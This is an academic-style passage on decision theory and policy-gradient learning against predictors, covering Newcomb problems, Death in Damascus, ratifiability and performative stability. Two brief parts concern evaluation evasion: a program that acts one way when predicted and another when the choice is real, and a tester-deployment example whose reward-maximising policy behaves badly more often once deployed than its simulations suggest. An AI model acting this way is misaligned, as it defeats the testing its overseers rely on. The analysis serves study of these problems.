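In Heller and Mohlin's model, each individual has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two individuals with different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sometimes deceives the other. The deceiver sees the partner's preferences perfectly and can make the partner believe anything about the deceiver's intended action. In all other matches, both players see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium based on them.

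Heller and Mohlin proved that, in almost all games, every stable population plays efficiently in every match. For games in which a player can punish a partner by holding the partner's payoff below the efficient level, they also found the condition for an efficient outcome to be stable: the material gain from deviating must be smaller than the *effective cost of deception*. This is the smallest value obtained by dividing the cost of each higher cognitive level by the probability that it deceives someone at the lowest level.

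In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. Suppose that only one higher level is available, and that being at that level lowers a player's payoff by 0.3. If players at that level deceive ordinary players half the time, the effective cost of deception is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Cooperation is then not stable, because a deceiver gains 0.5 on average and loses only 0.3. If they succeed one time in five, the effective cost is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and cooperation is stable.

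When the sophistication needed to deceive others reduces fitness only slightly, the population has no stable state. Even mutual defection is unstable, because it is inefficient. This result assumes that individuals at the same cognitive level always read each other correctly, a strong assumption that Heller and Mohlin relax in an extension. Under this assumption, a mimic must be more sophisticated than its victims, and the extra sophistication reduces its fitness.

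A predictor that runs an agent's program observes the policy's behaviour directly instead of relying on an outward sign, so the agent can't show one policy and follow another unless its program can tell a prediction from the real choice. Such a program could one-box during the prediction and two-box when the choice is real.

### Topper's tournaments

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) used simulated selection to argue for functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed and which is closely related to updateless decision theory. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a decision function, and takes into account everything else that depends on the same function, such as a twin's choice or a predictor's forecast.

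In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population contains functional agents, unconditional cooperators, and causal agents, who always defect. Before choosing, each agent sees a signal of its opponent's type that is correct 90 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each type, the functional agents work out that they should cooperate only when the signal indicates another functional agent. They average 6.8, while causal agents average 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1.

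Topper then simulated 10,000 agents over hundreds of generations. In each generation, about 1 per cent of the agents reproduced and a further 0.1 per cent changed type at random. High earners were more likely to reproduce, and low earners were more likely to die. Functional agents came to dominate when the signal was right about 65 per cent of the time or more. When it was right 60 per cent of the time or less, they always defected and did as well as causal agents. Functional agents also came to dominate in all six runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

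Topper concludes that functional agents can invade a population of causal agents, but the evidence for this is weaker. When causal agents began with a large majority, functional agents took over only because of mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Topper reports that functional agents started to cooperate with each other when the two groups were about equal in number. The payoffs imply that this should happen earlier, because cooperating on the signal should be advantageous once functional agents exceed about 6 per cent of the population. Below that share, they gain nothing from recognising each other, and only chance can make them more common.

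Another simulation used Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the larger box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing both full. If the agent finds the larger box empty, it takes the smaller reward. Functional agents one-box when

(2α − 1) × larger reward > α × smaller reward

where α is the predictor's accuracy. With rewards of 10 and 5, α has to be above 2/3. The threshold is lower than the usual 0.75 because a one-boxer who meets a mistaken predictor still gets 5. When Topper chose the rewards and the accuracy at random, functional agents quickly took over in three of six runs.

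In the last game, agents tried to guess two thirds of the average guess in a population that also contained random guessers. Functional agents guessed 21.05 in the first round, which was exactly right, and causal agents guessed 23.68. But Topper had programmed the causal agents to ignore one another's guesses when estimating the average, and acknowledges that this makes them rather shallow. A causal agent can predict what other causal agents will guess without assuming it controls them. The game therefore rewards a more accurate model of the population and provides little evidence about decision theory.

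Topper left out agents that follow evidential decision theory because of the theory's "problems and unpopularity". In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents could also treat their own cooperation as evidence that a similar opponent will cooperate, so that simulation does not show that functional decision theory does better than evidential decision theory. The transparent Newcomb problem would separate the two theories, because an evidential agent takes both boxes once it sees the money. Topper hoped that selection could help settle what counts as rational, but the simulations can show only which types earn more in the chosen environment.

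The environment also contains no mimics, because Topper fixed the accuracy of the signals in advance. A mimic would send the same signals as functional agents but always defect. In a population made up almost entirely of functional agents, it would earn 9.4 on average while they earned 6.7. Mimics would therefore spread until they made up about 44 per cent of the population. The functional agents, who know how common each type is, would then stop cooperating, and everyone would earn 4.

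## Where does gradient ascent stop, and are those points ratifiable or stable?

A population stops changing when every surviving type earns the same reward. Gradient ascent stops changing a policy when the update is zero, or when it would push some probability below 0 or above 1. Such a policy is a *stationary point* of the update. It is stable if the update corrects small deviations from it, and unstable if the update enlarges them.

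In a predictor environment, gradient ascent can stop at different policies depending on whether it uses the score-function estimator or the true gradient. The estimator returns only the action term. With two actions, that term is zero at a mixed policy only if both actions have the same value, and the policy is then ratifiable. The true gradient is zero where the action term and the predictor term cancel, which can happen even when one action has a clearly higher value than the other.

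### Death in Damascus with a travel cost

Suppose that the journey to Aleppo costs 4, and let x be the probability that the man makes it. Death again draws its own sample from his policy. Staying is worth 10x, and fleeing is worth 10(1 − x) − 4, or 6 − 10x. Therefore

J(x) = x(6 − 10x) + (1 − x) × 10x = 16x − 20x²

The action term is 6 − 20x and the predictor term is 10 − 20x. They reach zero at different points, and their sum reaches zero at a third, x = 0.4:

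| Chance of Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Action term | Predictor term | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | +4 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | +2 | 3.2 |

Gradient ascent with this estimator stops when the man flees 30 per cent of the time. Fleeing 40 per cent of the time would raise his chance of survival from 42 to 48 per cent, which is worth 0.6, and would raise his average travel costs by only 0.4. The estimator misses this gain because it comes mostly on the days when he stays at home and Death has gone to Aleppo.

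True gradient ascent stops at 0.4, where J is highest. At that point staying is better than fleeing by 2, so the best policy is not ratifiable. The point at 0.4 is stable under the true gradient and the one at 0.3 is stable under the estimator, and a learner that switched from the true gradient to the estimator would drift back from 0.4 to 0.3.

A higher travel cost makes the difference larger. If the journey costs 10, fleeing is never better than staying, so the only ratifiable policy is to stay and die, which earns 0. The best policy is still to flee a quarter of the time, which earns 1.25.

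With no travel cost, the two terms are equal and both updates stop at 1/2. The travel cost makes the terms unequal, because a man who escapes by fleeing gets 6 and one who escapes by staying gets 10.

### Stationarity and performative stability

The points where the estimator stops have a counterpart in performative reinforcement learning. Mandal defines a weaker version of performative stability, which holds if no small change of policy would raise the return to first order in the environment that the policy induces. A policy meets it exactly when a quantity called the local stability gap is zero. In a one-state problem with no future to consider, the gap is

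max_a q_π(a) − J(π)

The gap is zero for a ratifiable policy and positive for any other. In the travel-cost problem it is 0 at x = 0.3 and 0.8 at x = 0.4. In the Newcomb problem it is 5p, so it is 0 for always two-boxing and 5 for always one-boxing.

With many states, the local condition is weaker than performative stability because it weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. Suppose an agent never enters a room, and would take an action worth −1 inside even though another worth +1 is available. The room has no weight because it is never visited, and entering looks bad because the agent would then take the −1 action. The local gap is therefore zero, but the agent would gain 1 if it both entered and took the +1 action.

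Neither ratifiability nor stability guarantees a good return. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced performative stability for supervised learning, shows that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain assumptions. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable model can be the worst one.

A version of their example has a single parameter θ. People respond to the model by producing data z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. If z stays fixed, the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining shrinks θ by a quarter. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and converges to 0. But the loss after people have responded is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to 0 as θ shrinks. Retraining therefore settles at the parameter with the highest loss, even though each round minimises the loss on the latest data.

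There may also be no stable policy if the predictor's response is discontinuous. Suppose the man goes to Aleppo with probability x, Death waits in Aleppo if x is at least 1/2 and in Damascus otherwise, and travel is free. Whatever x is, the man would do better to go to the city where Death isn't, but if he always went there, Death would wait there instead. An agent that follows the action term therefore crosses back and forth over x = 1/2.

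*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restores stability in supervised learning by letting the learner draw a model at random from a mixture, with the environment responding to the drawn model. In the example with Death, the man could use x = 0.5 half the time and x = 0.49 the other half. Death is then in each city half the time, so any fixed alternative earns 5 on average, compared with 4.95 for the mixture. He can make this gap as small as he likes by bringing the two policies closer together. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that a single stable model can replace such a mixture if the objective is well behaved and similar predictions produce similar data.

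Mandal finds that mixtures help less in reinforcement learning. An algorithm that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions with higher values brings the local gap of its mixture to zero, however the environment responds. Full stability is harder, because the policy can also change where actions lead. In one of Mandal's examples, some mixtures have a local gap of zero, but for every mixture, some alternative policy does better by at least a fixed positive amount.

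### A stationary point between two outcomes

The coordination game against a copy pays 2 if both pick a and 1 if both pick b. If x is the probability of picking a, then

J(x) = 2x² + (1 − x)² = 3x² − 2x + 1

The action term and the predictor term are both 3x − 1, so both updates have a stationary point at x = 1/3. This policy is ratifiable, but it minimises J, with a return of 2/3. Both updates move x further from 1/3 whether it starts above or below.

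This point separates the starting policies that lead to a from those that lead to b. An agent that starts at x = 0.3 ends up always picking b and gets 1, while one that starts at x = 0.4 ends up always picking a and gets 2. Their initial returns are almost identical, at 0.67 and 0.68. Replicator dynamics with random pairing have the same dividing point.

Following the true gradient doesn't help a learner that starts on the wrong side. At x = 0.3, picking *a* slightly more often lowers J, even after the copy has responded, because most of the extra attempts don't match the copy's choice. Both endpoints are ratifiable, so ratifiability doesn't distinguish them.

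*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a similar trap for two agents with separate policies. Each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, but how it leaves one of the states depends on whether the other agent is also in that state. The agents would do best if both chose a, but softmax policy gradient converges to both choosing b if it starts close enough to that outcome.

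### When the only ratifiable policy is the worst

Bell and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent with the same action probabilities as the agent, separates the two updates completely. Whenever their moves differ, the agent is equally likely to have won 1 or lost 10, which averages −4.5. If r, p and s are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, then

J = −9(rp + ps + sr)

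The agent's and opponent's moves differ most often when the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. That policy has the lowest possible J, −3, and is the only ratifiable one. Any pure policy earns 0 but is not ratifiable. For example, if the agent always plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper would earn 1 against that opponent.

True gradient ascent moves towards whichever action has the highest probability at the start. If rock starts slightly more probable than the other actions, the agent ends up playing rock almost every time and its return approaches 0. If two actions tied exactly for the highest probability, they would stay tied and the agent would approach an even mixture of them, which earns −2.25, but any small deviation would break the tie.

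The score-function update also moves away from the even mixture, but in a spiral. If the agent begins to play rock slightly more often, the opponent does too, so paper gains a little value and scissors loses ten times as much. The update therefore shifts probability away from scissors and towards both rock and paper. As paper becomes more common, scissors becomes attractive, and so on. Near the even mixture, each full turn multiplies the distance from it by about 19.

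In the limit of very small steps and no sampling noise, the agent never settles. It stays close to rock, then paper, then scissors, and each stay is eventually about 1,000 times as long as the last. A programmer could easily mistake one of these stays for convergence. The agent's average return approaches 0, which is far better than the return it would get from the ratifiable policy.

The size of the loss determines the direction of the spiral. If a loss were the same size as a win, the agent would circle the even mixture at a constant distance. If it were smaller, the agent would spiral inward.

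Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents, which learn action values, do not converge in this game either. Their simulations support this, and ε-greedy agents also switched between the three moves at lengthening intervals. Bell and colleagues did prove non-convergence for another three-action problem, which they call the Repellor Problem. Its only ratifiable policy is again the even mixture, and close to that mixture, taking an action slightly more often raises its value. Every continuous environment has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it.

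### Slow learning near pure policies

A softmax policy adds another complication, because its gradient becomes small near every pure policy, good or bad. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient in an ordinary decision process. For an action a in state s, it is

d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits the state, and A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average there. An action that the agent almost never takes has almost no gradient, even if its advantage is large.

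In a one-state problem, the score-function update has the same form. It is exactly zero whenever all the actions the policy takes have equal values, even if an action it never takes would be better. Bell and colleagues call such a policy *weakly ratifiable*. Every pure policy is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing in the Newcomb problem. But a softmax policy can approach always one-boxing but never reach it, and the estimator then pushes it away, slowly at first.

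The true gradient in the Newcomb problem, +5p(1 − p), has the same difficulty at the other end. The table shows how long exact gradient ascent with η = 0.1 takes to reach p = 1/2:

| Starting chance of one-boxing | Slope of J with respect to θ | Steps to reach p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | about 220 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | about 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | about 20,000 |

Halving the starting probability of one-boxing roughly doubles the wait. A learner that has to estimate the gradient from samples may also get no data on one-boxing, since at p = 0.0001 it has about a 90 per cent chance of never one-boxing in 1,000 rounds. A very small gradient is therefore weak evidence that a policy is close to the best one. The same problem appears in the guarantee for the performative policy gradient, where the coverage number is 1/p here and so grows as p shrinks.

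The slowdown comes from the parameters, because the slope of J with respect to p is always 5. A method that adjusted p directly with the same step size would move it from 0.0001 to 0.5 in one step and to 1 in the next.

In ordinary decision processes, softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy if the starting states cover the whole environment and the learner has exact gradients. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that the shortfall in return shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. But *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows that the constant multiplying 1/t can be enormous. In a predictor environment, the learner may never reach the best policy, because J can have several local maxima.

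### Optimal policies, evidential equilibria and causal equilibria

The stationary points of the true gradient also have an interpretation in the decision theory of *imperfect recall*, where an agent may face the same decision several times without remembering the earlier occasions. A predictor that samples the policy creates such a problem if we count each sample as one of the agent's own decisions. The agent then can't tell whether it is making the real choice or supplying a sample. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* makes this point about Newcomb's problem.

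Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, compare three standards for a policy:

- An *ex ante optimal* policy has the highest J.
- In an *evidential equilibrium*, no change to the action probabilities in a single situation would raise J, if the change applies every time the agent is in that situation.
- In a *causal equilibrium*, the agent never expects to gain by changing one decision while all its other decisions follow the policy, including any others in the same situation.

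The causal agent here divides its belief between the possible occasions as a thirder would.

Every optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that the causal equilibria are exactly the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points* of J, where no allowed shift of probability raises J to first order. The causal equilibria are therefore the stationary points of exact gradient ascent on the action probabilities.

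The connection holds because the slope of J for an action equals the causal agent's expected utility from taking it once, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent faces the decision. A small policy change affects the real choice and every sample, but to first order its total effect is the sum of the effects of changing each decision alone.

In the travel-cost problem, for example, the agent at x = 0.4 thinks it is equally likely to be the real traveller or Death's sample. If it is the real traveller, staying in Damascus is better by 2. If it is the sample, choosing Aleppo sends Death there, and the real traveller averages 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 10 = 4.4. Choosing Damascus sends Death there instead, and the real traveller averages 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Aleppo is therefore better by 2 for the sample, which cancels the advantage of staying for the real traveller.

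The best policy is therefore a causal equilibrium in Tewolde and colleagues' sense, but it is not ratifiable. The ratifiability test holds Death's response fixed, while their causal agent believes that it may be causing that response.

A causal equilibrium can be a poor policy. In the coordination game, always picking a, always picking b and the mixture at x = 1/3 are all causal equilibria. The only evidential equilibrium is always picking a, because changing the probabilities changes them for both the agent and its copy, so the agent can compare every value of x. In any problem with a single situation, the evidential equilibria are the optimal policies, so they also exclude the trap of always two-boxing against the majority-of-three predictor, which is a causal equilibrium.

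With more than one situation, an evidential equilibrium can be poor too. Suppose that the agent will face one of two prompts, A or B, with equal probability. The predictor samples its answer to each and fills the box only if both samples one-box. Then

J = 10 p_A p_B + 5 − 2.5(p_A + p_B)

Always two-boxing earns 5, and one-boxing more often after only one of the prompts lowers J. One-boxing after both would earn 10, but the evidential test changes the policy in one situation at a time, so it doesn't consider changing both responses together.

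Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. The problem is NP-hard even when there is only one situation and each term of J multiplies at most two probabilities. A one-sample predictor can produce any such J when the agent has many actions. Deciding whether some causal equilibrium reaches a given return is also NP-hard.

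Gradient methods can find a causal equilibrium to moderate accuracy in polynomial time. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same is true of evidential equilibria if the number of actions in each situation is bounded. A learner can therefore efficiently find an equilibrium to stop at, but in general it can't efficiently make sure that it has found the best one.

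### Which algorithms find good stationary points?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several algorithms on 61 problems. In some of them, a tester acts as a kind of predictor by simulating an agent before deciding whether to deploy it. In a simple example, the agent gets 10 for a bad action after deployment and 1 for a good one. The tester runs up to two simulations, each with probability 4/5, and the agent gets nothing if it behaves badly in either.

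If g is the probability of the good action, then

J(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

The first factor is the chance of deployment and the second is the average reward afterwards. The best policy behaves well about 55 per cent of the time and earns about 2.43, compared with 2 for always behaving badly and 1 for always behaving well. Exact gradient ascent on g finds the best policy unless it starts below g ≈ 0.02, in which case it converges to always behaving badly. An update that scored only the action after deployment would converge to always behaving badly from any mixed policy, because a bad action always earns more once the agent is deployed.

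The other problems include random decision trees and searches in which the agent has to forget, for privacy reasons, which unsuitable candidates it has already examined. The algorithms had up to twelve hours for the three largest of these searches and up to four hours for every other problem. Apart from Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the global optimum if it finishes, they all look for KKT points:

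| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient method | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

The projected gradient method moves the probabilities along the gradient and then returns them to the nearest valid policy. AMSGrad adapts its step sizes to past gradients. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much each action would have gained over the current policy, and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. The "plus" version resets negative totals to zero.

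Regret matching usually converged faster than the projected gradient method, often by orders of magnitude, and it has no learning rate to tune. The researchers gave the projected gradient method the best of four learning rates on each problem and AMSGrad the best of 27 settings, so careless tuning does not explain the result.

On the simulation problems that Gurobi solved, the other methods reached the same optimal value. On some of the random problems, they found lower values than Gurobi. For example, on one with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi found 0.53 while the others found 0.49 or 0.50.

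These methods also do very badly in some constructed examples. In one, J is (x^k − ε)²/ε for a probability x, where ε and k set the shape of the curve. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, a random starting point leads to x = 0 about 79 per cent of the time. The return there is 0.1, compared with 8.1 at x = 1. Regret matching has its own weakness, a very large first step. When J is 16x²(1 − x)², it jumps from almost any start to x = 0 or x = 1 and stays there with a return of 0, although x = 1/2 would give a return of 1.

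All these methods calculated exact gradients from the full decision tree, which includes the tester's rule. The comparison therefore shows how to search once the predictor term is known, but not how a learner could estimate that term from its rewards.

### Deliberation as a learning process

Philosophers have studied a similar process in a single agent's deliberation. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes Brian Skyrms's model, in which the agent assigns a probability to each act it might choose. It raises the probability of whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. Its inclination is evidence about the forecast, so it then revises its beliefs about the forecast and compares the acts again.

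If the agent calculates expected utility causally and expects the forecast to match its current inclination, the difference in expected utility between the two acts is the action term. Deliberation therefore moves in the same direction as the score-function update. It ends in two-boxing in the Newcomb problem and at a 0.3 probability of choosing Aleppo in the travel-cost problem.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce each developed a causal theory of deliberation that leads to such a mixture in Death in Damascus. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that staying and fleeing have the same expected utility at that point, so either is permissible. But the mixture is the only choice the agent would not want to change after making it. Joyce's agent can carry out the mixture with a chance device, while the agent in Skyrms's model can choose only pure acts and remains undecided.

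When the journey costs 1 and Death is right 99 per cent of the time, the two acts have equal causal expected utility if the probability of fleeing is about 0.449. Khan gives this probability as 0.474, which is the value that maximises J if Death reads the policy with that accuracy. As in the example with a cost of 4, the best policy has a higher probability of fleeing than the ratifiable one.

Skyrms also modelled an evidential deliberator. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells had argued that such an agent would come to two-box, because once it knows its own beliefs and desires, its act tells it nothing more about the box. Skyrms assumed that the evidence from the act disappears as the agent becomes certain what it will do. For example, let one-boxing raise the agent's probability of a full box by 4p(1 − p), where p is its current probability of one-boxing. With payoffs of 10 and 5, the evidential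 advantage of one-boxing is

40p(1 − p) − 5

This is zero at p ≈ 0.15 and p ≈ 0.85. Deliberation that starts below 0.15 ends in two-boxing, while any other mixed start leads to stable indecision at 0.85. For the majority-of-three predictor, the slope of J is 60p(1 − p) − 5. This has the same form, so gradient ascent also has a trap at two-boxing and a stable mixture near one-boxing.

Huttegger argues that the agent shouldn't stop at 0.85, because at that point its act is still evidence about the box, and further thought could explain why. In the model, this evidence keeps weakening as deliberation continues, whatever the agent is inclined to do. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but it always ends up two-boxing. Huttegger accepts that this may fail if the agent's choice depends on factors it can't discover by reflection.

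Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus with a travel cost of 1 and finds that the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that Death is in Aleppo if the agent flees, and a 1 per cent chance if it stays. If the two figures move towards each other at the same rate, they meet at 50 per cent. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the agent becomes certain to stay. If the two initial chances had added up to less than 90 per cent, it would have become certain to flee.

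In Huttegger's model, the agent can be certain of staying in Damascus and still think Death equally likely to be in either city, because the model does not tie the agent's beliefs about Death to its final inclination. A policy-gradient learner, however, gets its rewards from a Death who reads its current policy. As the learner stays more often, it finds Death in Damascus more often, so the value of staying falls and the learner returns to a mixture of staying and leaving.

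## When does policy optimisation agree with evidential and updateless decision theory?

A search for the highest J compares policies together with the responses they produce, so it resembles evidential reasoning more than causal reasoning. How closely the two match depends on what the evidential agent conditions on, and when. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found two natural ways to apply evidential theory to an agent that acts and observes many times. An *action-evidential* agent predicts its next observation from its history and its next action. A *policy-evidential* agent also takes into account everything it would do later, including in situations that may never arise:

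Action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action)

Policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action, policy for later steps)

The two agree if only one decision remains. Causal decision theory has only one version, because a causal agent doesn't treat its actions, current or planned, as evidence.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent takes this refusal into account from the start, so it thinks infection less likely and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count the refusal as evidence until a kitten appears, so it sees the doctor. A causal agent sees the doctor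 and pets the kitten.

### Choosing a policy before any observation

If an agent chooses its whole policy at the start, the evidential expected utility of a policy π is

E[total reward | the agent's policy is π]

An agent's expected utility conditional on choosing policy π equals J(π) if the agent has accurate beliefs about how the environment responds to each policy, and if that response is the only link between the environment and the choice of policy. Maximising J is then the same as evidential choice among policies. It is also the same as updateless choice if the updateless agent's prior matches the distribution J averages over.

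An agent that chooses a single action by evidential reasoning also one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. If it has not yet settled on a policy, it can treat one-boxing as evidence that it has a one-boxing policy, and therefore that the opaque box is full.

The policy-evidential agent of Everitt and colleagues reconsiders its choice after every observation, so its plans can include only actions it will still prefer when the time comes. In one of their examples, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents avoid looking because they know they would take both boxes after looking.

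*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters reveal the opaque box's contents unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent pays because it expects about $999,999 if it stays ignorant and one-boxes, but about $1,000 if it learns the contents and takes both boxes, since a reliable predictor would have foreseen that choice and left the opaque box empty. In a search over policies, paying has no advantage, because the policy of keeping the dollar and one-boxing whatever the box contains earns $1,000,000 from an accurate predictor.

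A causal agent may pay to commit itself to one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for two-boxing. If the predictor has not yet made its prediction, the causal agent signs, one-boxes and ends up with $700,000. The policy with the highest J one-boxes without the contract and receives the full $1 million.

### When the observation comes first

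In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Topper simulated, the larger box is full only if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing both full. Let q be the probability that the policy does so, and suppose that the predictor draws one sample of that response. An agent that finds the larger box empty takes the smaller reward. With payoffs of 10 and 5,

J(q) = q(10q + 15(1 − q)) + 5(1 − q) = 10 − 5(1 − q)²

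J is highest at q = 1, so the best policy leaves the 5 behind even when the agent can see the 10. An evidential agent that sees both boxes full takes both, as a causal agent does, because it already knows what they contain and its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. An accurate predictor therefore leaves the larger box empty for both agents, so each earns 5.

J is also very flat near its maximum. An agent that takes both boxes one time in ten when they are full loses only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.5 for doing the same in the opaque version. The extra 5 it sometimes takes from full boxes almost makes up for the times the predictor leaves the box empty. A learner that estimates J from noisy rewards would therefore find it hard to tell q = 0.9 from q = 1.

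Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city, but only if the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The two pure policies have

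J(pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

J(refuse) = 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

A traveller who follows evidential or causal decision theory gains nothing by paying once they are in the city, so they would refuse. The driver usually predicts this and leaves them behind.

The hitchhiker who pays has at least had the lift. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent pays and gets nothing. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. If q is the probability of paying, then

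J(q) = 0.5 × (−100q) + 0.5 × 10,000q = 4,950q

J is higher for a policy that pays. But Omega asks only after the coin has landed tails, when paying costs $100 and gains nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying.

An evolution strategy that scored each perturbed policy over many coin tosses would learn to pay. An ordinary policy-gradient learner would learn to refuse, because it records the agent's choice only on tails, where paying always loses money. It would still learn to refuse if Omega knew the agent's random seed, because on heads the agent takes no action that the learner could reinforce.

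### Paying for good news

In those three problems, J favours giving up money that an evidential agent would keep after its observation. In XOR blackmail, J favours keeping money that an evidential agent would give up. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's work, presents this problem as a clearer test of evidential theory than the older examples. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 in repairs. A trustworthy predictor then sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends this letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter.

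After reading the letter, an evidential agent reasons that paying would mean it has no termites, while refusing would mean it has them. It pays $1,000 for the better news. Suppose that one house in ten has termites. Then

J(pay) = −100,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −100,900

J(refuse) = −100,000

The policy affects which houses get letters, but not the chance of termites. If the agent's policy is to refuse, letters go to the one house in ten that has termites, and if it is to pay, they go to the other nine. Abram Demski (2017) notes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that an agent that selects its policy in advance will therefore refuse. An evidential agent would make the same choice if it could settle its policy before the letter came.

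Isaacs and Levinstein accept this example but prefer one that needs no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, then show the prisoner a light in each of two rounds. Each light is either red or green, and the probability of red is 0.9 if the prisoner will be tortured and 0.1 if not. Whenever the prisoner sees red, they can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The captors erase the prisoner's memory between rounds, and the prisoner is certain of making the same choice each time.

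A prisoner who sees red and doesn't pay thinks torture is 90 per cent likely. One who pays might be in the second round, having seen green in the first. The two lights would then cancel out, leaving a 50 per cent chance of torture. Paying therefore lowers the estimate, to about 87 per cent if the prisoner counts the possible occasions as a thirder would. An evidential agent that minds torture enough will pay. But J depends on what happens to the prisoner, and torture has probability 1/2 under both policies, so the only effect of the paying policy on J is an average cost of $1.09.

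This case depends on disputed views about memory loss. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one rival view, the prisoner learns from seeing red only that a red light appears at least once, and paying is then no longer evidence of a better outcome.

Memory loss can also lead an evidential agent to count the same benefit twice. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), a person wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell the wakings apart. Choosing Left pays 5 on heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking on tails, so J is 2.5 for Left and 2 for Right. On waking, a thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3. A thirder who also reasons evidentially credits the present choice with the payoffs from both tails wakings, and calculates 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3 for Right and 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 for Left. They therefore choose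 Right, although it has the lower J.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

An older objection to evidential decision theory uses a correlation that doesn't involve prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares assign a value of 1,000 to smoking and 1,000,000 to avoiding cancer, and put the chance of cancer at 99 per cent with the lesion and 1 per cent without it.

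Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90 per cent of those people smoke, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. A survey would find cancer in 89.2 per cent of smokers and 10.8 per cent of non-smokers. An evidential agent that uses these figures values smoking at 109,000 and refraining at 892,000, so it refrains.

A search that varies policy parameters at random would find something else. The noise is independent of the lesion, so half of the smoking policies and half of the non-smoking ones run in agents that have it:

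| | Chance of cancer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose to smoke | 89.2% | 109,000 |
| People who choose not to smoke | 10.8% | 892,000 |
| Agents given a smoking policy at random | 50% | 501,000 |
| Agents given a non-smoking policy at random | 50% | 500,000 |

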